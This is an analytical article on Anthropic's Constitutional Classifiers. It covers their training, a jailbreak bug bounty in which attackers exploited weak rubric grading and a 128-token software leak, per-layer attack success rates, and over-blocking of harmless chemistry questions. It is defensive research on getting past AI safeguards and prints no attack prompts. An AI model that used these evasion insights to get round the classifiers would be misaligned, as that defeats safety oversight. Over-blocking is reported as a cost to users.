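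The drawback of the cumulative maximum is that, over a long answer, one token can receive nearly all the corrections from the gradients, which determine the direction in which training adjusts each weight. At the fourth token, the cumulative maximum is still the third token's 0.61, so the correction applies to that score and not to the fourth token's own 0.30. Early in training, when the scores are still close to arbitrary, the token receiving most of the corrections may have nothing to do with the danger. Sharma and colleagues report that the cumulative maximum improves performance but can make training unstable.

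They therefore start with each token's own probability and move gradually to the cumulative maximum:

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\cdot\sigma(z(t_{1:T'})) + \omega\cdot\max_{\tau \le T'}\sigma(z(t_{1:\tau}))$$

Here $\tau$ runs over all positions up to the current one. The weight $\omega$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, then stays at 1. It reaches 0.5 after 37.5% of training, when the four scores in the example are as follows.

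| Token | Own probability | Highest so far | Score at $\omega = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.455 |

Only the fourth token's score changes, because only its probability has fallen below an earlier peak. The new score is half of 0.30 plus half of 0.61, or 0.455. Part of the penalty already goes to the peak, while the rest still corrects the fourth token.

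The mixture matters only for training. When the classifier is in use, the highest score so far first passes the threshold at the same token as an individual score does, so checking either one stops the answer at the same place.

Sharma and colleagues list the gradual transition among their practical tips. They say it kept training stable without harming performance on streamed answers, but they give no figures. The transition only partly solves the problem with innocent openings, because the cumulative maximum lowers the penalty on tokens after a peak but not on those before it. In the harmful version of the example, the first two tokens still incur penalties of 3.91 and 3.00.

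In 2026, Sharma and colleagues proposed a different loss that deals with the openings directly. At the setting they used, it weights each position in proportion to $e^{z}$, so positions with low harm scores count for very little. For the four scores above, the weights are about 1%, 3%, 76% and 21%. The classifier is now barely penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score, but heavily penalized for a false alarm in a harmless answer. They also average the logits over 16 consecutive tokens during training, a step this example omits, so that one stray token cannot get an answer flagged.

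The new loss stopped more attacks than either the cumulative maximum or the gradual mixture, which suggests that the 2025 loss could have been improved. But the comparison used a fixed collection of old attacks and tested only linear probes, which are small detectors that read the guarded model's internal activations. A fully fine-tuned output classifier might have gained less from the new loss.

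### The type of task and the starting model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the two classifiers needed different designs. They trained each kind of classifier both ways, once to complete the sentence in a fixed prompt and once with a value head. Completing the sentence worked better for both, by a larger margin for the input classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers* offers three explanations for why predicting a word works better than using a value head, but doesn't test them separately. Predicting a word is closer to the model's original training, so the model can draw more easily on what it knows about language. A value head adds new weights that must be trained from scratch and may fit the training examples too closely. The fixed prompt also specifies the task and the possible answers.

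Sharma and colleagues kept the value head for the output classifier, even though it was less accurate, because it made streaming simpler to implement. In the prompt they publish for judging answers, the question for the classifier comes after the answer, so the system would have to repeat that question after every token to get a verdict at each one. A value head can score each token as the answer is generated, without repeating the question.

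For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also runs offline monitors that examine conversations afterwards. They have more time and computing power than the real-time classifiers, so they perform better and make up for some of those classifiers' limits. They cannot stop an answer, but they help Anthropic estimate how often something harmful gets past the classifiers, and they sometimes reveal a new jailbreak.

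In the second test, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku: the base model, which has learned only to predict text; a version further trained to be helpful, honest and harmless; and a helpful-only version. They used the same data and training settings each time. The base model produced the best classifiers for both inputs and outputs.

Sharma and colleagues think the other two models had already acquired ideas about harm that conflicted with the constitution. For example, a model trained to refuse may treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while this constitution covers explosives only when they relate to chemical weapons. Such a model would also have to unlearn its habit of refusing requests about other crimes. This explanation is less convincing for the helpful-only model, whose extra training should have weakened that habit, and they say only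 that similar reasons probably apply to it. The chemical-weapons classifier started from the base model.

This result may not always hold. Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers from the older Claude 3 Sonnet family on about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. Their best classifier was the largest, and it started from a model that had already gone through the further training. The smaller classifiers started from base models, so size could explain the difference in performance, and the study was not designed to compare starting points. Still, a model with refusal training can evidently become a strong classifier, at least if it is large enough.

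### Does the classifier stop the answer in time?

Most of the automated tests ran the output classifier on complete answers, so they didn't measure how early it flags a harmful one. A classifier could correctly flag every harmful answer and still be useless if it did so only at the last sentence, after the user had read the rest.

Sharma and colleagues tested how often users would see harmful text before the output classifier stopped an answer. They ran about 10,000 attack attempts against the chemical-weapons version of the system, which blocked 96.7% of them. Some of the blocked attempts had passed the input classifier, and only the output classifier caught them. The researchers cut off each of those answers at the first token whose score exceeded the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A prompted language model then compared each fragment with a helpful-only model's answer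 to the same question. It judged 117 fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system usually blocks early enough, which seems fair for the system as a whole. Roughly 330 attempts got past both classifiers, and another 117 were stopped too late. Even if all 330 had drawn a harmful answer, which is unlikely, the system would have failed on about 447 attempts, or 4.5%. Late stops would make up about a quarter of those failures, and a test on complete answers alone would have missed them.

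The 1.17% is also a poor measure of how promptly the output classifier reacts, because its denominator includes all the attempts that the input classifier had already blocked. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many answers the output classifier cut off. If it cut off 1,000, nearly 12% of them would have revealed something harmful first, but if it cut off 5,000, the share would have been a little over 2%.

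How much a fragment helps an attacker depends on the question. Part of one answer is of limited use to someone who needs dozens of detailed answers. But an attacker could collect fragments from many attempts, and the test treated each attempt separately. The count of 117 is also approximate, because the verdicts came from a single prompted model.

The test simulated the cut-off and assumed that the system would stop exactly where the score crossed the threshold. In a live system, a separate output classifier can score a token only after the guarded model has produced it, which according to Cunningham and colleagues adds a delay of at least one pass through the classifier. The system must either hold each token back until it is scored or risk showing it too soon. The software around the classifier can also fail, as it did in the prototype, where an implementation error let some text through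 after the classifier had flagged it.

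## The prototype and its bug bounty

The prototype was the first system that Anthropic opened to a large group of outside attackers. It guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier, both fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find out whether classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks at all, so they chose the design and thresholds for robustness and accepted more refusals and computation.

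The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Few people ask a chatbot about weapons, so most of these refusals must have been false positives. Sharma and colleagues call the refusal rate impractically high.

The prototype's 44% refusal rate also makes the attackers' failure harder to interpret, because a system that refused everything would defeat every attacker. Suppose an attack takes five messages, all disguised so well that the prototype treats them like average traffic. If refusals were random, the probability of all five getting through would be 0.56 to the fifth power, or about 6%. Refusals aren't random, and the prototype probably blocked scientific questions more often than other traffic, which would make the attack even harder. The test could therefore show that a very strict system withstands determined attackers, but not that a system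 ordinary users would tolerate does too.

### Inviting people to break it

A bug bounty, common in cybersecurity, is a reward that a company offers to outsiders who find and report faults in its products. Anthropic announced one for universal jailbreaks on 8 August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company invited applications until 16 August and promised to contact selected applicants in the autumn. The experiment lasted two months, according to Sharma and colleagues' post, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) refers to researchers who joined "last year". The attacks therefore probably took place in late 2024, but these announcements give no exact dates.

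Anthropic already ran an invitation-only programme for safety problems in its released models, so Axios seems to have overstated slightly when it reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. The new programme let outsiders attack a safeguard before Anthropic had deployed it. Anthropic also mentioned cybersecurity as a possible target in its announcement, but the prototype and the test questions covered only CBRN weapons.

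HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, handled the reports. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405, all but six of them through its public announcement page. Applicants described their experience and answered open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. Most invitees had tried to jailbreak language models before, and some hunted bugs full-time. The group also included university professors and motivated newcomers.

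Of the people who accepted an invitation, Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and that the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

Participants received ten questions about CBRN weapons and could use any technique to get the guarded model to answer them. The researchers describe the questions as "non-infohazardous", presumably because the answers would do little harm if they spread. They also told participants how the system was built. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions they got the model to answer.

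For most of the programme, participants who submitted a report learned which answers had passed and could then try once more. Sharma and colleagues argue that this made the test harder for the defence than real life would be, because a non-expert who wants to build a weapon has no grader to identify the model's good answers. Their argument is reasonable, although participants did not learn the answers' scores.

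### How long the attackers tried

A failed attack is only informative if the attackers made a serious effort, so Sharma and colleagues estimated how many hours people had spent. They had no timesheets, so they used logs of every query.

The researchers estimated how long participants worked by dividing time into equal intervals and counting each interval in which a participant sent at least one query. With half-hour intervals, for example, someone who sent queries at 2:05, 2:20 and 3:40 would have worked in two intervals, for a total of one hour. Because the estimate depends on the interval length, the researchers also asked participants during the programme how many hours they had worked, and paid $50 for each survey response, whatever the answer. They then chose the interval length that best matched the hours reported by 69 respondents.

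Applying this method to everyone gives an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary comes from the low end of that interval.

The interval is wide because the researchers checked their method and found it overconfident. They first used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the survey responses and measures how much the estimate varies. They then split the 69 respondents at random into groups of 45 and 24, fitted the interval length on the larger group and predicted the total hours of the smaller one. Over 1,000 such splits, a range meant to contain the true total 99.9% of the time contained it only about 90% of the time, so they used that wider range for their 90% interval. To check whether automated scripts had inflated the estimate, they left out queries sent too fast for a person, which changed it by less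 than 150 hours.

The estimate does not correct for people overstating their hours, a possible bias the researchers acknowledge. If respondents overstated their hours by 25% on average, the low end of the interval would fall to about 2,600 hours, which would still be a substantial effort.

Anthropic paid participants only $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Most earned less than that, because the money went mainly to those whose reports answered questions. Skilled attackers with better-paid work available may have given up early, and the test is weak evidence of what someone with much more at stake would have achieved.

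### Grading an answer with a rubric

To decide on payments, Anthropic had to judge whether an answer contained enough dangerous detail. Having a specialist read every answer would have been slow, so Sharma and colleagues used rubric grading, which compares an answer with those of a helpful-only model. This method works for any question that calls for a detailed answer.

1. A helpful-only model answers the plain question, without any jailbreak, five times.
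2. Another language model lists the key details in each answer and groups them by topic. For the loaf, the topics might include the amount of starter, the ratio of flour to water, the length of the first rise and the oven temperature.
3. A model merges the lists into a single rubric of details that recur across the answers. Suppose the rubric for the loaf has 12 topics.
4. The researchers score the helpful-only answers against this rubric and take the average. Even these answers usually cover only about two-thirds of the topics, because each leaves something out. In this example, the average is 8.
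5. If an attacker's answer is in code or in another language, a model first turns it into plain English. Participants also had to submit a decoded version themselves.
6. A grading model checks the answer topic by topic. A topic earns one point if the answer contains at least one of its details, or something close in meaning.
7. The researchers compare the score with the average from step 4.

Anthropic judged answers by two thresholds. To earn money, an answer had to cover at least half as many topics as the helpful-only answers did on average, rounded up, which is 4 in the example. For a stricter analysis afterwards, Anthropic checked whether the answer had a similar level of detail to the helpful-only answers, which would mean 8 topics.

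The researchers later ran automated tests on the chemical-weapons version with a lower bar, a quarter of the helpful-only average, with a minimum of two topics. As a final step, a model checked whether each answer addressed the question, based on the question, the answer and the score. The researchers found that this check reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful. Because the bounty had a different bar and no final check, its success rates are not directly comparable with those from the automated tests.

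The missing check matters because an answer earns rubric points for details wherever they appear. For example, if a guard forbids any discussion of sourdough, a baker could ask for a long guide to bread in general and get an answer that mentions salt, kneading, an oven temperature and cooling the loaf on a rack. Those four topics are enough to pass, but the answer doesn't explain how to make or use a starter, which sourdough requires.

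### What the attackers achieved

Participants submitted 113 reports through HackerOne. Reviewers marked 17 as not applicable. Sharma and colleagues then excluded nine that attacked the wrong domain and two that later submissions replaced, which left 85 for the detailed analysis.

No report answered all ten questions, even at half the detail. Nine reports answered more than six at that level, but no report answered more than five at the stricter threshold. Because an attacker can combine several jailbreaks, the researchers also pooled each participant's reports. The best participant's pooled reports met the stricter threshold on six questions.

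| Measure | Half the detail | Similar detail |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that answered all ten questions | 0 | 0 |
| Most questions answered in one report | More than 6, fewer than 10 | 5 |
| Most questions answered by one participant, all reports combined | No figure in the paper's text | 6 |

The result at half the detail is the more convincing of the two, because participants had a reason to reach that bar and received feedback on it. They earned nothing extra for more detail, so a participant who had barely passed a question did better to move on to the next one than to improve the answer. Nobody knows how many could have reached the stricter bar if Anthropic had paid for it. Sharma and colleagues list this missing incentive among the limitations of their test, and Anthropic later gave the same explanation for the low scores of successful answers in its public challenge of February 2025.

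The test also had a stricter standard for universality than the definition Sharma and colleagues use elsewhere, which requires a jailbreak to work on only the vast majority of questions in a domain. A report that answered nine questions out of ten could arguably meet that part of the definition but would still have failed the bounty. The nine reports with more than six answers probably weren't as close to succeeding as they look, because they did much worse when the researchers demanded similar detail.

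Sharma and colleagues also read the best reports and found that most relied on weaknesses in the grading. Some participants reworded a forbidden question until it was about something harmless. Others got the model to write answers so long that they covered many topics.

The paper prints partly redacted answers from two such reports, both to the same question. The rubric had 12 topics, and the helpful-only answers covered 9.2 of them on average, so an answer needed 5 to pass. One participant reached 5 by combining the answers to four prompts, two of which contributed no points. Another scored 8 with a single prompt. None of the printed answers names the substance in the question. Even so, the single-prompt answer scored only about one topic below the helpful-only average, so the stricter bar could also be exploited this way.

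The researchers conclude that such answers would be much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. They are assessing their own system, but the printed answers support their conclusion, at least for an attacker without training. An expert might be able to apply a general method to the forbidden case, but Anthropic was concerned with non-experts, who would not know which parts of the method to change.

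According to Sharma and colleagues, attackers target the weakest part of a system, which here seemed to be the grading. They point out that none of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on unguarded models even when the request is openly harmful. The participants evidently found it easier to hide what they wanted, which lost them much of the useful detail.

#### The choice of questions

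Success depended heavily on the question. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half the detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest at that level.

A universal jailbreak had to answer all ten questions, so no more than four reports could have qualified, however well they did on the other nine. Ten easier questions might have given a different result. Anthropic chose the questions in advance, but real attackers would bring their own, which could be easier or harder to get past the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered. They also note that they tested only a chatbot, so it is unclear how well classifiers would work in other settings.

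#### A fault outside the classifiers

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers investigated and found an error in the software that connected the classifiers to the model. The output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but the system sent the participant up to 128 more tokens before stopping.

In English, 128 tokens are roughly 100 words, enough for several specific details. A rubric with a pass mark of four or five topics doesn't require many more. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a universal jailbreak because the classifier itself had worked.

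Whether that is fair depends on the claim. The report is not evidence that the classifiers failed to recognise harmful text, and the fault was presumably much easier to repair than a gap in what they had learned. But the participant had attacked the whole system and received the text. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours therefore applies to the classifiers, not to the whole system. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the surrounding software as well.

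### What each layer stopped

Sharma and colleagues also used attack prompts from the bounty to compare the two classifiers. They counted an answer as harmful if it was at least half as detailed as the helpful-only model's answer. The last column shows the rates as counts per 1,000 prompts.

| System | Attack success rate | Harmful answers per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% | 160 |
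| Claude with refusal training | About 14% | 140 |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% | 20 |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% | 5 |

The helpful-only rate is low because many participants had changed the meaning of their questions, so even a model that answered them would not supply the details the original questions asked for. A random sample of prompts presumably also contains opening messages, tests of what the classifiers would let through, and ideas that participants soon abandoned.

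This also explains why refusal training lowered the rate by only about two percentage points. A prompt with nothing openly harmful in it gives Claude little reason to refuse.

The 0.5% makes the classifiers look more effective than they were, because most of the prompts could not have produced a harmful answer from any model. A more informative comparison is between the full system's 5 harmful answers and the helpful-only model's 160. By that measure, the full system let through about 3% of the attacks that could have worked.

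An attacker's overall chance of success can be higher than 0.5%, because people repeat and vary an attack while it fails and stop when it works. A participant who fails 199 times and then succeeds has a success rate of 0.5% but still gets the answer. The comparison shows how much each part of the system contributes, but the results per participant are a better measure of what a persistent person can achieve.

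Sharma and colleagues ran the same prompts against a rebuilt system with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, and even fewer attacks succeeded. They caution that nobody had attacked that system directly. Participants had tailored these prompts to the prototype's weaknesses, and the rebuilt system would have different weaknesses.

### From ten questions to a long project

To connect the bounty with real harm, Sharma and colleagues built a simple mathematical model. Like the earlier twenty-step example, it treats a weapons project as a series of $N$ steps that must all succeed. For each step, the attacker asks the AI model for help. If the answer is as detailed as a helpful-only model's, the step succeeds with probability 0.95. If it has half the detail, the probability is 0.5.

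Without a guard, every answer is fully detailed, and the chance of finishing the project is $0.95^N$. For the guarded model, the researchers start from their best participant, who reached the stricter bar on six questions out of ten. They assume that an attacker gets a fully detailed answer 60% of the time and an answer with half the detail the other 40%. The chance of success at each step is then

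$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

and the chance of finishing the project is $0.77^N$.

For 10 steps, the attacker succeeds about 60% of the time without the guard and about 7% of the time with it, a reduction by a factor of 8. For 50 steps, the chances are 7.7% and about 0.0002%, or 1 in 470,000, a reduction by a factor of about 36,000. The gap grows with the number of steps because the attacker must succeed at every one, with a chance of 0.95 per step without the guard and 0.77 with it.

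Sharma and colleagues report a reduction of five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, for 50 steps. The discrepancy probably comes from rounding or from how they averaged. They describe their figure as a median and use random samples from the model to show its uncertainty. In a typical sample, 30 of the 50 answers are fully detailed and 20 are not, which gives a reduction factor of $(0.95/0.5)^{20}$, or about 380,000. The average chance of success is higher than the typical one because a few lucky attackers get many more than 30 detailed answers. The published factor lies between those calculated from the typical and average chances.

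The researchers say the 60% figure probably overstates what attackers can do, because it comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, that participant had feedback from the grader, and the grading could be fooled. But nobody was trying to meet the stricter standard, so a motivated attacker might do better than 60%.

The assumption that the steps are independent matters more than the exact percentage. It means that getting a full answer at one step makes a full answer no more likely at the next. Suppose instead that an attacker has a 60% chance of finding a strategy that produces full detail at every step, and otherwise gets half the detail at every step. The chance of success at any single step is still 0.77. But 60% of attackers now have the same 7.7% chance of finishing 50 steps as they would without the guard, and almost none of the others finish. The overall chance is 0.6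 times 7.7%, or 4.6%, so the guard has reduced it by a factor of only 1.7.

A strategy that works at every step is a universal jailbreak. The model's large reductions therefore depend on the assumption that attackers don't find one, and the bounty set out to test that assumption. The model shows how much is at stake in preventing universal jailbreaks, but it adds no evidence that the prototype prevents them.

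Some kinds of dependence don't help the attacker. In the bounty, some questions were much more resistant than others. If the same 20 of the 50 steps are hard for every attacker and the other 30 are easy, the reduction is the typical factor of 380,000 rather than the average of 36,000.

Two other assumptions matter nearly as much. The researchers chose rather than measured the 0.5 chance that an answer with half the detail is good enough. If that chance were 0.8, perhaps because the attacker could find the rest in a textbook, the chance of success at each step would rise from 0.77 to 0.89. The attacker in the model also has only one attempt at each step, although Sharma and colleagues point out that a real non-expert could recover from some errors by asking again. With one retry after each failure, a step fails only if both attempts do. The chance of success then becomes $1 - 0.23^2$, or about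 0.947, with the guard, and $1 - 0.05^2$, or 0.9975, without it.

| Assumption, for a project of 50 steps | Chance without the guard | Chance with the guard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |
| One strategy gives full detail at every step, with a probability of 60% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7 times |
| An answer with half the detail is enough 80% of the time | 7.7% | 0.3% | 26 times |
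| One retry after each failed step | 88% | 6.6% | 13 times |

With any one of these changes, the reduction falls from tens of thousands to 26 or less. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their model as a precise estimate, and this caution applies especially to the factor of 100,000.

The retry row overstates the attacker's chances because it assumes that someone who fails at a step notices at once and can repeat it. Someone without training may discover that an answer was wrong only after spending time and materials on following the instructions, and may then not know which of several earlier answers caused the failure.

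## Reducing refusals of harmless requests

The classifiers tested in the bug bounty held off determined attackers but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered only chemical weapons, not the whole CBRN domain. They tried to reduce refusals to a level users would tolerate while still stopping most attacks.

### What changed after the prototype

Sharma and colleagues wrote a new constitution with a much larger section on harmless content. They generated more training data from it, used more kinds of augmentation, chose better hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and recalibrated the classifiers' thresholds. They also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly to reduce the computing needed.

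Recalibration alone would have cut refusals only by letting more attacks through. Better training data avoids that trade-off if it helps a classifier catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate. The developers can then raise the threshold until the classifier stops as many attacks as before but refuses fewer harmless requests. The researchers made all the changes together, so we can't tell from the overall fall in refusals how much each one contributed.

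When a classifier blocks a harmless topic too often, developers can add that topic to the constitution's list of harmless topics and retrain the classifier. For example, if it keeps blocking questions about chlorine in swimming pools, they can add an entry on keeping pool water clean, and the retrained classifier learns to let such questions through. The next round of testing might reveal a similar problem with pesticide labels, which they can then add to the list. The method depends on somebody noticing the mistakes, so it works fastest for topics that many people ask about.

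Anthropic was still using this loop in 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a later model, which Anthropic launched with safeguards that passed almost all biology requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The loop would probably achieve a smaller reduction on a classifier that was already fairly precise, because a classifier that blocks nearly everything has more room for improvement.

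### Choosing the thresholds

Because either classifier can block an exchange, false positives from both count against the same limits, and a stricter input classifier leaves less room for a strict output classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds. They chose the pair that caught the most attacks in their collection of jailbreak attempts while keeping the whole system within three limits:

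- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.
- On single-turn WildChat requests, the false-positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 5 percentage points over the unguarded model.

*WildChat* (2024) describes a dataset of 1 million real conversations with ChatGPT, containing more than 2.5 million turns. Users received free access in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously.

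Random conversations contain few harmless requests that a model is likely to refuse, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated them in bulk for *OR-Bench*. They had a language model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts in ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and then rewrite each one into five harmless prompts that still sounded suspicious. For example, a prompt about killing someone could become a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other language models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed.

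Many models refuse a large share of OR-Bench without any classifier. Claude 2.1, for example, refused 73% of the full set, although newer models generally refuse less. It therefore makes sense for the third limit to count only the increase in refusals over the unguarded model.

The invented figures below illustrate the choice among four pairs of thresholds. The columns for multi-turn WildChat conversations and OR-Bench give increases in percentage points.

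| Input threshold | Output threshold | Attacks caught | WildChat, several turns | WildChat, single turn | OR-Bench | Within all limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 88% | 0.2 | 1.5% | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 93% | 0.4 | 2.4% | 3.5 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 94% | 0.3 | 3.1% | 4.6 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 97% | 0.5 | 3.9% | 5.8 | No |

The last pair of thresholds catches the most attacks but exceeds the limit on OR-Bench, so the developers would choose an input threshold of 0.6 and an output threshold of 0.9. A classifier that handled suspicious-sounding prompts better might lower the OR-Bench figure from 5.8 to below 5, and the developers could then use the last pair.

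These limits were fairly generous. In their 2026 follow-up paper, Sharma and colleagues generally set thresholds so that a classifier refused only 0.1% of WildChat.

### Why 44% and 0.38 points are not comparable

Sharma and colleagues found that the chemical-weapons version raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. This figure isn't directly comparable to the prototype's 44%, because it measures the increase over the unguarded model, while the 44% counts all refused traffic. The two systems also had different constitutions, and a classifier that covers only chemical weapons can mistakenly block requests on fewer subjects than one that covers all CBRN weapons.

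The rebuilt system that the researchers ran on the bounty prompts is a fairer comparison because it combined the improved method with the prototype's constitution. Its false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

| System | Domain | Result on Claude.ai traffic | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% | All refused traffic |
| Improved method, prototype's constitution | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% | False positives |
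| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points | Increase over the unguarded model |

With the subject held constant, refusals fell from 44% to 1.74%, a factor of about 25. The difference between total refusals and false positives hardly affects this comparison, because Claude's own refusals can account for only a small part of the 44%. The remaining drop, from 1.74% to 0.38 percentage points, is a factor of about 4.6. The narrower constitution probably explains much of it, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

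Some of the 25-fold fall must have come from raising the thresholds, which made the classifiers less strict. But if that had been the only change, more of the bounty prompts should have succeeded against the rebuilt system than against the prototype. Fewer did, which suggests that the classifiers had also improved, although nobody had designed attacks for the rebuilt system.

On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a 1.74% false-positive rate means 17,400 wrongly blocked conversations a day, while an increase of 0.38 points means 3,800 more. The higher figure is the relevant one for judging how guarding the whole CBRN domain with the early 2025 method affects users.

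### Nineteen conversations

The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations by free and paying users of Claude.ai, so it amounts to 19 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues state in the post accompanying the paper that the increase was not statistically significant. They calculated the error bars as if each refusal rate were a separate estimate. For example, if Claude refused 100 of the 5,000 conversations without classifiers and 119 with them, treating the results as separate samples would give a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.2 to +0.95 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the difference would not be significant.

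That calculation overstates the uncertainty if both results come from the same 5,000 conversations and the same answers from Claude. A classifier can add a block but can't undo a refusal by Claude, so the classifiers would have caused all 19 extra blocks. The only uncertainty would then be how well the sample represents the rest of the traffic. A rough 95% interval for the increase is 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points, or 10 to 28 conversations in the sample. If Claude wrote new answers for the second measurement, some of its refusals would have changed by chance, and the interval would be wider.

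The classifiers therefore did block some harmless requests, even though the result was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to give a precise rate, particularly for a system meant to run on millions of conversations. Anthropic later reported that a newer system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, which it called an 87% drop from 0.38%. If the starting rate was between 0.2% and 0.55%, the drop could be anywhere from 75% to 91%.

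In 2025 the researchers presented the 0.38-point increase in refusals as evidence that the classifiers were practical to deploy, but in their 2026 follow-up they wrote that the refusals and the computing required had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

### Testing against generated attacks

To check that the system still stopped attacks, Sharma and colleagues chose ten questions about chemical weapons and used software to disguise them in many ways, combining published jailbreaks, techniques that Anthropic's own testers had found while attacking prototypes, and text changes such as translation and ciphers. They kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

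They also built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts with disguises that did not appear in the augmented training data. Some used new jailbreaks, and others targeted systems guarded by classifiers. A classifier that had only memorised the disguises in its training data would do badly on this set.

The attack success rate fell from 86% for Claude alone to under 5% with the classifiers. The post gives the second figure as 4.4%. On 5,681 attempts, this would mean about 4,890 successes without the classifiers and 250 with them. (The post attributes the same percentages to 10,000 generated prompts, while the paper attributes them to the held-out attempts.)

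Attacks on Claude without classifiers succeeded far more often here than on the bounty prompts, where about 14% succeeded. This was largely because the filter had removed prompts from this set that even a helpful-only model would not have answered harmfully.

The grading was also stricter on the defence than in the bounty, because it set a lower bar for counting an answer as harmful. If the helpful-only answers to a question covered nine topics on average, an attacker's answer needed to cover only three to count as a success, compared with five in the bounty. A separate model discarded refusals before grading.

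The researchers compared their fine-tuned classifiers with three made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first had only instructions, the second also reasoned in writing before deciding, and the third had 32 examples from the training data. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped more attacks than any of these and added fewer refusals on Claude.ai. This is a good result because the two aims usually conflict. Cui and colleagues tested 32 language models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

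#### Why human attackers are a harder test

Automated tests let developers run the same attacks against every version of a system, which makes comparisons quick and fair. They are weaker evidence of how well a system will resist human attackers, because each generated attempt is fixed before the test starts. A person who is refused can guess why, change one detail and try again, and can also build on a nearly good enough answer that the automated test would count as a failed attack.

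Sharma and colleagues recommend having a good set of attacks for "hill climbing", which means repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes that improve its score. They also chose the two thresholds by how many attacks in their jailbreak collection the system caught. Tuning two thresholds on thousands of attempts probably has little effect on the final score, but many rounds of design decisions guided by similar attacks could make that score better than the system's performance against new kinds of attack.

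The 5,681 attempts are also less varied than their number suggests. They share ten questions and a limited set of techniques, so a classifier that fails on one technique is likely to fail on many attempts. The 4.4% would be accurate to within about half a percentage point if the attempts were independent, but they aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Sharma and colleagues found that no single disguise obtained answers to all ten questions, which they took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. This sign proved unreliable in February 2025, when Anthropic let the public attack a chemical-weapons safeguard of the same kind and one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

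### The burden on chemists

The remaining false positives were mostly in conversations about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick out WildChat conversations that were almost certainly about chemistry, then drew 1,000 at random, half with a single turn and half with several. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the number of refusals. This increase was about nine times as large as the one on general traffic.

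The paper describes these conversations as benign, but the selection prompt covered only whether they were about chemistry. A few of the 34 extra blocks may therefore have been correct. Sharma and colleagues consider the increase moderate.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers on chemistry questions from two standard language-model benchmarks. The false-positive rate, meaning the share of these harmless questions that the system blocked, was 1.50% on MMLU, which covers a broad range of school and college subjects. It was 26.05% on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions written to be hard to answer with a web search.

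The researchers attributed this to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult technical content, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. The training data may also be partly responsible. Most entries in the harmless chemistry group concern school, the home and common industrial processes, so the classifier may have seen much less harmless research chemistry. A graduate-level question about making or purifying a compound could then resemble the restricted material more than the harmless examples.

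To see how these rates would affect one person, suppose they make ten harmless requests in a day and the classifiers are equally likely to block each one, independently of the others.

| Type of request | Share blocked by the classifiers | Chance that all ten get through |
|---|---|---|
| Average Claude.ai conversation | 0.38% | 96% |
| MMLU chemistry question | 1.50% | 86% |
| WildChat chemistry conversation | 3.4% | 71% |
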